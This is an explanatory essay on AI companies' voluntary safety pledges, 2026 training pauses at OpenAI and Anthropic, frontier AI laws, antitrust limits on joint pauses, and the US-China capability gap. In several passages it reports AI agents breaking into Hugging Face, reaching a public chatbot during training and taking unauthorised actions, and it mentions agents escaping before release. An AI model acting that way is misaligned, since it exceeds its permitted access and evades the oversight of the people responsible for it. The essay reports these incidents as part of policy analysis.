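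*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find faults. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

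The average score was 52 percent, or 54 percent in the version Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met 25 of the 30 indicators, Google met 24 and Apple met 4. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17 percent, and 11 had published nothing that earned a point. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the American AI Safety Institute test their models.

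These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company might guard its weights well without disclosing how. The scores can also be too high. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made neither got the points automatically. Inflection, Palantir and Scale AI each scored 37 percent overall, and up to 4 of each company's 11 points may have been automatic.

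It is also hard to tell whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI had outside experts attack GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before the White House ceremony, and would probably have continued this kind of testing anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they have done to keep it and whether they would have done it anyway, but the White House required no such report. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy" after the first year.

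Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Each also agreed to set its own limits on acceptable risk and publish them in a safety framework. Four more companies later made the same promises.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published a frontier safety policy. The other eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), had not, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). So 60 percent of the signatories kept the easiest of their promises, to publish a document. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, also concluded that companies had fallen short, according to the Journal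 of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). A company that published a policy could keep its promises simply by setting limits that its models were unlikely to reach.

### A withdrawn pledge and several pauses

In 2023, Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It rolled this commitment back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe. Under the new policy, it would not have to pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

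This is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma, which Anthropic had tried to escape. The pledge required little of Anthropic in 2023, when models were far from the danger it described. By 2026 the company might have had to act on it, and its rivals had not assured it that they would stop too.

Six months later OpenAI did pause some training. It had found that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. Smaller training runs, tests and product work continued,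 according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI says the new security rules brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The only figure it gives is for monitoring, which takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. Monitoring continues to use computing power after a pause ends, so it may matter more to the race than the two-week pause did. If the monitoring system reports a serious breach and staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the model's work.

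Anthropic said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had stopped riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and suspended outside tests of their hacking skills. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traces the pause to incidents the company reported in late July, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. The two statements are consistent because the pause did not cover all training, but the public learned of the pause only when Anthropic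 chose to disclose it.

The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI's September pause covered tests of its most capable models as well as training. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position but did not say by how much. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says TechCrunch linked the pause to further security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

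Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Unlike earlier delays, this one was not caused by an incident. Anthropic wants to use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.

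The delay will set the company back somewhat less than six weeks, because smaller experiments continue, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out. Those experiments let researchers improve their methods before the big run starts.

Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the wait could grow over time. It is now less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to require, and it delays the company little because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would let them work 20 percent faster, they could do 14 days of work with the old model in 14 / 1.2 = 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back by about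 2.3 days. A 90-day wait would set them back by 15. If the new model doubled their speed, the losses would be 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore delays research most when a new model would speed it up a lot, which is also when there is most reason to study the model first.

Outsiders can check very little of this. They can see when a company releases a model, but not when it starts or stops training one. They also cannot tell what the company would have done without the safety concerns, since a company short of chips might put off a training run anyway. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had so little spare computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Both companies would take a serious risk by inventing a pause, since hundreds of employees would know, but they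 could more easily exaggerate how much they gave up by pausing.

The pauses show that frontier developers sometimes slow down without a law requiring it, even when a rival might gain. That is more restraint than a strict reading of the prisoner's dilemma would predict. But most of the pauses followed break-ins or other incidents, all have been short or partial, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

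### The "race to the top"

Amodei has a theory, which he calls the race to the top, of why good conduct should spread. A careful company publishes its safety techniques, so rivals can copy them. Its reputation attracts recruits and customers, and rivals adopt the same practices to compete for them. It also publishes detailed analyses of its risks, which help the public judge the whole industry. Amodei says the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In the two-developer example, the race to the top works if a good reputation is worth more than the one point a developer gains by rushing.

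The evidence for this is best for practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and eleven more companies had published similar ones by the time of METR's count. The Seoul summit also put pressure on those companies, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI soon matched the commitment.

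OpenAI has sometimes set the example instead of Anthropic. It announced its August pause before Anthropic revealed its own, and it published perplexity scores that competitors can use. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. This fits Amodei's theory in one respect, since companies seem to want to look at least as responsible as each other.

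The theory fits the pledge to pause much less well. This was probably Anthropic's most demanding promise, and the company weakened it because it could not count on others to pause too. The benefits of a reputation for safety can justify publishing a policy or hiring a team of evaluators more easily than losing months of progress. The Next Web describes a similar reversal in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for the industry to slow down together, and then released the model.

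Amodei concedes that his strategy involves "a real tension", because a company that leads has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the field. Thezvi replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races, towards better safety and towards superintelligence, and that even its best safety practices are far from adequate. He adds that the company could influence others from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks it would have less influence there. The strategy reduces risk only if better safety practices across the industry make up for the time lost to faster progress. Nobody has measured either effect, but METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast as before, which gives some idea of how much the safety practices would have to achieve.

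Thezvi also doubts part of Amodei's evidence about recruits. People who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to say that its safety practices attracted them, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about safety. Thezvi still thinks the effect is usually good.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

Evaluators inside a company could check much of what the public cannot. Anthropic says it has begun working with some evaluators. According to thezvi, the companies are letting evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee has, because they want to protect their intellectual property and find the arrangement expensive.

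The access an evaluator needs depends on the question. An evaluator would mainly need records of chip activity to confirm that Anthropic did not start pretraining in November, and those records reveal little about the company's methods. Judging whether a model is aligned may require the model itself, its training data and conversations with the people who built it. Companies could therefore let outsiders verify their pauses soon, even if they continue to argue about wider access.

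On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal safety controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Altman has said they also agreed to develop standards and best practices, and suggested perplexity as a starting point. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

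The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one way, because auditors can see things that a company would not publish. But it will help the public only if auditors can report what they find. The vague promises in the 2023 White House commitments were hard to score, and the accord's "best practices" could be just as vague. A company that ignores the accord risks harming its reputation and displeasing President Trump, which may matter because he has already temporarily banned one company's model. But his response depends as much on his opinion of the company as on how safe its models are.

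### When rivals agree to slow down

According to Siddiqui, Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival developers. Such coordination could break competition law. Three lawyers, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), discussed this legal risk in November after Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

A company can legally pause AI development on its own, even if a competitor then does the same, but companies that agree to pause together risk breaking antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit what they produce as illegal without considering its benefits. A company can be fined $100 million or more, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

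Concern for safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the court replied that only Congress could decide that competition was harmful. Frontier developers could argue that a model that escapes human control is a different kind of danger from a badly built bridge, but a judge might not agree.

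Some cooperation carries much less antitrust risk. Rivals can usually do safety research together, share information about attacks, and agree on how to test a model, because none of this determines what they will sell or when. A shared method of calculating perplexity would probably be acceptable for the same reason, but a joint promise not to train any model beyond a certain perplexity looks much more like a limit on output.

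The government could remove the antitrust obstacle. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. The federal government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Companies would get this protection only if the government followed the act's procedure, so a signing ceremony at the White House would not be enough. Congress could also grant an exemption, or impose the same limit on every company, which would make an agreement unnecessary.

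### The laws on frontier AI

California nearly enacted a much stronger law than any it has now. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed to be able to shut it down completely. The bill would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because its coverage was based on models' size and cost rather than how people used them.

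A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure and has applied since January 2026. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The table compares these laws with the EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
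|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same companies as in California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce their risks, protect weights, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours |
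| Highest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Power over a model | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU | None | None |

For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million in California. The company takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A fine that small would not deter a developer that expected to gain months on its rivals, though the publicity might.

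#### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, itself test their models, and order them to reduce a serious risk. If that fails, it can take a model off the European market. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to meet the duties. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the law and show in another way that it does.

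It is too soon to judge the Commission's new powers, which it had held for only four months at the start of December 2026. The Commission took two years to investigate and fine Musk's social network X under another digital law, the Digital Services Act.

#### What California's law has changed

SB 53 requires large developers to write and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not specify how safe their models must be. The developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

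SB 53 has turned a promise that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories failed to keep into a legal duty for the largest companies doing business in California. Its effect on the content of their frameworks is less clear. In *Voluntary commitments*, Anthropic explains that it complies with SB 53 through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it. Thezvi sees this as a sign that a company can write one document for the regulator and follow another. Anthropic could reply that companies would promise less if every voluntary improvement became a legal obligation.

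Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law would not have prevented this even if the pledge had been part of the company's compliance framework. SB 53 can make a developer follow its current framework, but the developer can change that framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Enforcing California's SB 53 depends on how clearly a company writes its safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without some safeguards that the group believed OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the passage in question was ambiguous. The state's attorney general, who alone can seek fines under the law, would have to prove what OpenAI had meant by its own rules.

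The duty to report incidents also has gaps. For example, it covers deaths and injuries that result from loss of control of a model, but nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the break-in qualified, but OpenAI disclosed it publicly anyway.

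#### SB 813 and private certification

Another Californian bill, SB 813, as introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have had the attorney general license private organisations to certify that AI developers met safety standards. Certification would have been optional, and a certified developer would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its AI.

This would give small states and busy prosecutors access to expertise they lack. It would also let companies choose who certifies them, which raises the same problem as letting them choose their evaluators. Amodei now opposes the central bargain in that version of the bill because he thinks complying with safety rules should not shield a company from liability.

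#### Which rules can stop a training run

None of these laws lets a regulator stop a training run. The EU AI Act comes closest, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, which may be before training ends. But the act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and the Commission can withdraw a model only after that point. California and New York can fine a company for breaking its own rules or hiding an incident. China can suspend a public chatbot but has no similar power over models that a company uses only internally.

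A company could therefore train a model that its own staff considered dangerous and use it to do AI research, as long as it published the documents and filed the reports that each law requires. The EU could stop it from selling the model to Europeans. Amodei wants to close this gap with a power to block training and internal use, and the Sanders-Casar bill would close it with a pause. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls the combination of testing and pacing rules in Amodei's essay "something close to a license to train" and considers it the essay's most far-reaching idea.

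The laws may still have influenced the pauses of 2026 indirectly. Executives knew that regulators would ask what they had done after an incident, and that a poor answer would strengthen the case for tougher rules. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that a legal duty made it pause, and none of the laws in force required a pause.

### Federal preemption and the next Congress

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. Supporters of preempting state AI laws argue that a company cannot sensibly train a different frontier model for each state, so the strictest state would in effect set the rules for the whole country. They object that California legislators would then be making rules for Texans, who never voted for them. Opponents reply that Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, and that overriding state laws before it does would leave companies with no binding rules.

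In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. A judge has to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

Companies can comply with several state laws fairly easily at present, because New York rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53. A company can use much of the same framework for both but must track two reporting deadlines. Compliance would be much harder if states began to demand different tests or set different limits on training. The case for a single federal rule is therefore stronger for the powers Amodei wants than for the disclosure that states require now.

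Thezvi agrees with Amodei that a federal law on frontier AI should be a floor that states can exceed. He would let Congress override state laws only on the specific points the federal law covers. He is more willing to accept national rules on everyday matters such as labelling AI-generated content, deepfakes and child safety. A floor would leave SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 in place, while a broad federal ceiling could override all three.

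Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Parekh reports that Democratic senators are preparing a comprehensive AI bill and that some senators want a special committee on AI. He expects Congress to move slowly and the states to keep legislating, especially because several new governors won in November after promising tougher rules for data centres.

Democrats will also need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and Trump could still veto the bill. In the most plausible compromise, Republicans would accept binding federal duties and Democrats would accept some preemption. Trump has said he does not mind guardrails and has long wanted a single national standard, so he has something to gain from such a deal. Whether it would slow the race depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. A federal version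 of SB 53 that overrode the states would give companies one set of forms to complete, but it would also stop California from passing anything like SB 1047 again.

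## Whether a country that slows down loses its lead

An American law would slow American developers, and the usual objection is that Chinese developers would then overtake them. Whether they would depends on how far behind they are and how much of their progress comes from following American work. A developer that mostly follows will also slow down when the leader does.

### How far behind China is

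Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models usually measure how long ago American models reached today's Chinese level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts this with how long China will need to reach today's American level, which is a forecast that depends on future chips, talent and research. A slowdown would change the forecast, but people debating one have to rely on the backward-looking measurement.

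Epoch AI measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and an October finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* both compare models on hacking tasks. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk also estimates how far behind China would be if it could not follow American work.

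| Estimate | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed, on hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Chinese and American | 6 to 7 months, or 13 to 14 without following |

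The four-month figure is low partly because of how Epoch AI defined a tie. An open-weight model counted as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the simulations Epoch ran to allow for uncertain scores. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on scores alone Kimi was at least five months behind. But Kimi's true score could have been between 148 and 159, so the two could still count as level under this lenient test. Requiring a higher score raises the average lag to six months. This comparison also includes open-weight models from any country, whereas the seven-month average covers all Chinese models since 2023.

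AISI's range comes from two kinds of test of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular hacking skill, the model did about as well as models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such networks. Both lags are shorter than most of those AISI measured in 2025, which ranged from 6 to 10 months.

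China seems to be further behind on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested how well Kimi K3 could turn flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. It did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded, by contrast, that the gap has "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March. But a small difference in score can take months to close. In Epoch's open-weight comparison, the average gap of 8 points was only about 5 percent of the leader's score but amounted to a lag of four to six months.

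The true gap is probably larger than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models* finds a gap almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, as on public ones. Some of the difference may arise because the testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform worse. American developers also often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's author would add two months to the American lead for this reason.

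### The gap without American help

ChinaTalk bases its 13-to-14-month figure on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Based on past experience, America's sixteenfold advantage in compute should give it a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese developers recover 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training on the answers of American models.

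These figures fit a simple rule, in which each doubling of the compute ratio adds 3.25 months:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(American compute / Chinese compute)

At 3.25 months per doubling, a ratio of 16 is four doublings, or a gap of 13 months. Winning back 6.5 months is equivalent to two doublings, or a factor of four, which matches 80,000 Hours' comparison of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

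Nobody has observed Chinese developers working without American models, so the 6.5-month estimate rests on little evidence, such as experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from its own R1 model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds little reason to expect China to make up the difference by using its chips more cleverly, as some people think it would. Developers with more compute can run more experiments, pay higher salaries and copy Chinese methods too.

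China could also improve the ratio without new chips by pooling the ones its companies already have. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* (2025) imagined a Chinese national project with 10 percent of the world's advanced AI compute, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the largest American project. By the rule above, the American lead would be only two to three months.

### How followers gain from a leader

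Distillation is the best-documented channel. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports Anthropic's finding that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Distillation using 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

Researchers disagree about how much distillation contributes to a frontier model. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which brings larger gains and which each developer has to do itself. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged" and finds them largest in areas where a developer has not yet built its own training process. Coding seems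 to be one of the areas where China has gained most. ChinaTalk points out that American companies now hide their models' reasoning but cannot hide the code a model writes for a customer.

Followers also save time by using methods that others have shown to work. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, some with several times less compute. American developers pay high prices for new data and practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, and suppliers often sell the same material more cheaply a few months later. Spies and departing employees can take unpublished methods, and someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished product.

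Finally, Chinese developers rely on American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, including more than a million gaming graphics cards in 2026, and get others from smugglers. The largest source is renting chips abroad. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew with suitcases full of hard drives to Malaysia, where they had rented servers, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

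If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have fewer new American answers and methods to copy. They would have just as many chips, and perhaps more if American companies needed fewer and the US government let Nvidia sell the rest to China. Thieves would also have more time to steal any finished model that an American company was holding back.

### What half speed would cost

Take a lead of 7 months, and let American developers run at half speed for 6 months, so that they make 3 months of normal progress. If Chinese developers keep their pace, they make 6 months of progress, and the lead falls to 7 + 3 − 6 = 4 months. But if half of China's progress comes from copying, and that half slows in proportion, Chinese developers make 3 months of progress on their own and 1.5 by copying. The lead is then 7 + 3 − 4.5 = 5.5 months. These inputs are illustrative, and anyone can put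 in others:

lead lost = months of slowdown × (1 − leader's speed) × (1 − share copied)

If American developers slowed to half speed and China kept its pace, the 7-month lead would last 14 months. It would last 28 months if half of China's progress came from copying American work. If American developers stopped completely, the lead would last 7 months in the first case and 14 in the second. The 7-month figure is close to the estimate by Scher and colleagues that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

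Nobody knows how much of China's monthly progress comes from distillation. The institute estimates that distillation wins back half of the lead, which is not the same as half of monthly progress. When a slowdown began, Chinese developers would still have a stronger American model to learn from, and they might not run short of things to copy for months. The lead after six months could therefore be closer to 4 months than to 5.5.

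Copying cannot take China past the United States. Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to agree. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. It adds that Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that distillation would at best keep closing the gap.

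### Limits on compute or automated research

ChinaTalk considers two ways in which the United States might slow down alone. In the first, the government limits the compute that developers can use or how much AI research they can automate. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a chunk of its lead this way but probably not all of it, because capability grows slowly with compute and China is short of chips. By the rule above, cutting American compute by a quarter would shorten the lead by a little over one month, and cutting it by half would shorten the lead by 3.25 months, which is about half of the actual American lead. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore depends on the limit being fairly modest.

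A limit on automated research is harder to assess. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance explains about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which implies that the company would progress at very roughly 60 percent of its present speed without it. Six months at that speed would shorten the lead by about 2.4 months if Chinese developers kept their pace. The loss would grow as AI became better at research, especially if Chinese developers had started to automate their own. Epoch AI expects automation to favour whoever has the most compute, so limiting it would also remove one reason to expect the American lead to grow.

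Qian argues that China's engineers, electricity and data would not matter much during a slowdown, though people who expect China to catch up anyway often point to them. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the chips China lacks.

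### Delayed release

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American developers keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before they release it. If they hold a model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers must wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk therefore expects the real gap to stay about the same or widen. The gap that the public sees would shrink for a time, because Chinese developers would be catching up with older American models.

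ChinaTalk acknowledges that delaying releases is not really pacing, since capabilities would grow as fast as before. A delay would not stop agents from escaping before release, as OpenAI's agents did. It would preserve the lead only if nobody stole the unreleased models and Chinese developers learn mainly from models on sale and less from papers, recruits and purchased data.

Delays could also harm the people who defend hospitals, banks and power grids. These defenders can use the best closed models to prepare before open-weight models catch up. If American companies released their models six months later and Chinese developers barely slowed, defenders would lose most of that time to prepare unless they got early access.

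China might not use an American delay to go faster. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that in 2023 Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators worked out the first approvals. He thinks the same system could respond to AI that is good at hacking.

Many proposed rules would reduce a country's lead much less than either scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing models for the ability to cause mass casualties, and calls these relatively cheap. A developer that needed an extra week to comply would lose at most a week of its lead.

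### Export controls

In a September essay that Qian quotes, Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips from China so that American developers have more time for safety. He already supported export controls in January 2025, when he argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made them even more important, though many people took that success as proof that the controls had failed. Chhabra (2025), presenting Anthropic's case to the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

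By the compute rule, if the stricter controls Amodei hopes to gain from halved China's compute, the ratio would rise from 16 to 32 and the lead would grow by 3.25 months. US developers could then work at half speed for six and a half months and still have their current lead, even if Chinese developers didn't slow down. Selling China enough chips to double its compute would shorten the lead by the same 3.25 months. Neither change would take full effect at once, because a new model takes months to train.

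Export controls seem to reduce China's supply of AI chips when governments enforce them. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. China cannot yet make up the shortfall itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic cites an analysis putting Huawei's total compute at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

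Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that his company has lost the Chinese market because of export controls, and that selling China more chips would keep its developers using American technology. He has an obvious commercial interest, but Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to become fully self-reliant in chips. Controls could therefore increase the American lead for a few years but help create a strong Chinese competitor later.

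The Chinese government's behaviour weakens Huang's case. When the US approved sales of the H200 chip in January 2026, the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect Chinese chipmakers. It evidently wants self-reliance whether or not Nvidia can sell to China. AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that China might make large numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if export controls were weakly enforced, and in the late 2030s if they were strictly enforced. Controls can therefore support an American slowdown of a year or two much better than one lasting decades.

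Chinese critics object to the idea of slowing down behind a protected lead. China Daily, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, relays similar comments from China's Global Times. The industry analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no American company would slow down and that each only wanted the others to. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that he was too cynical. But the critics are right that Amodei wants to preserve the American lead, which he has openly stated as his aim.

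A Chinese paper, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), also defends distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. American developers use it on their own models, and some sell tools for it (CNAS, 2026). Anthropic objects to competitors collecting its models' answers on a huge scale without permission.

Stopping distillation would help American developers less than it first appears if they then slowed down. Their lead might grow from 7 months to about 13.5, but Chinese developers would no longer slow down when American ones did. In the example, after six months at half speed, American developers would lead by 10.5 months, compared with 5.5 if distillation continued. But the longer lead would shrink twice as fast and run out after 27 months at that speed, while a 7-month lead with half of China's progress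 copied would last 28.

### What evidence would settle the question

Two changes in the autumn of 2026 provide a rough experiment. Anthropic says early evidence shows its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The US Commerce Department also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases because it has fewer chips, and that the gap could grow to nine months.

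If the defences hold and China depends on American models as much as ChinaTalk thinks, the gap should widen towards 13 months during 2027. If the gap stays at six or seven months, Chinese developers can evidently keep up without much copying, and the 4-month result in the example is a better guide than the 5.5-month one. A wider gap would be harder to interpret, because the loss of rented chips and faster progress at American companies could also explain it.

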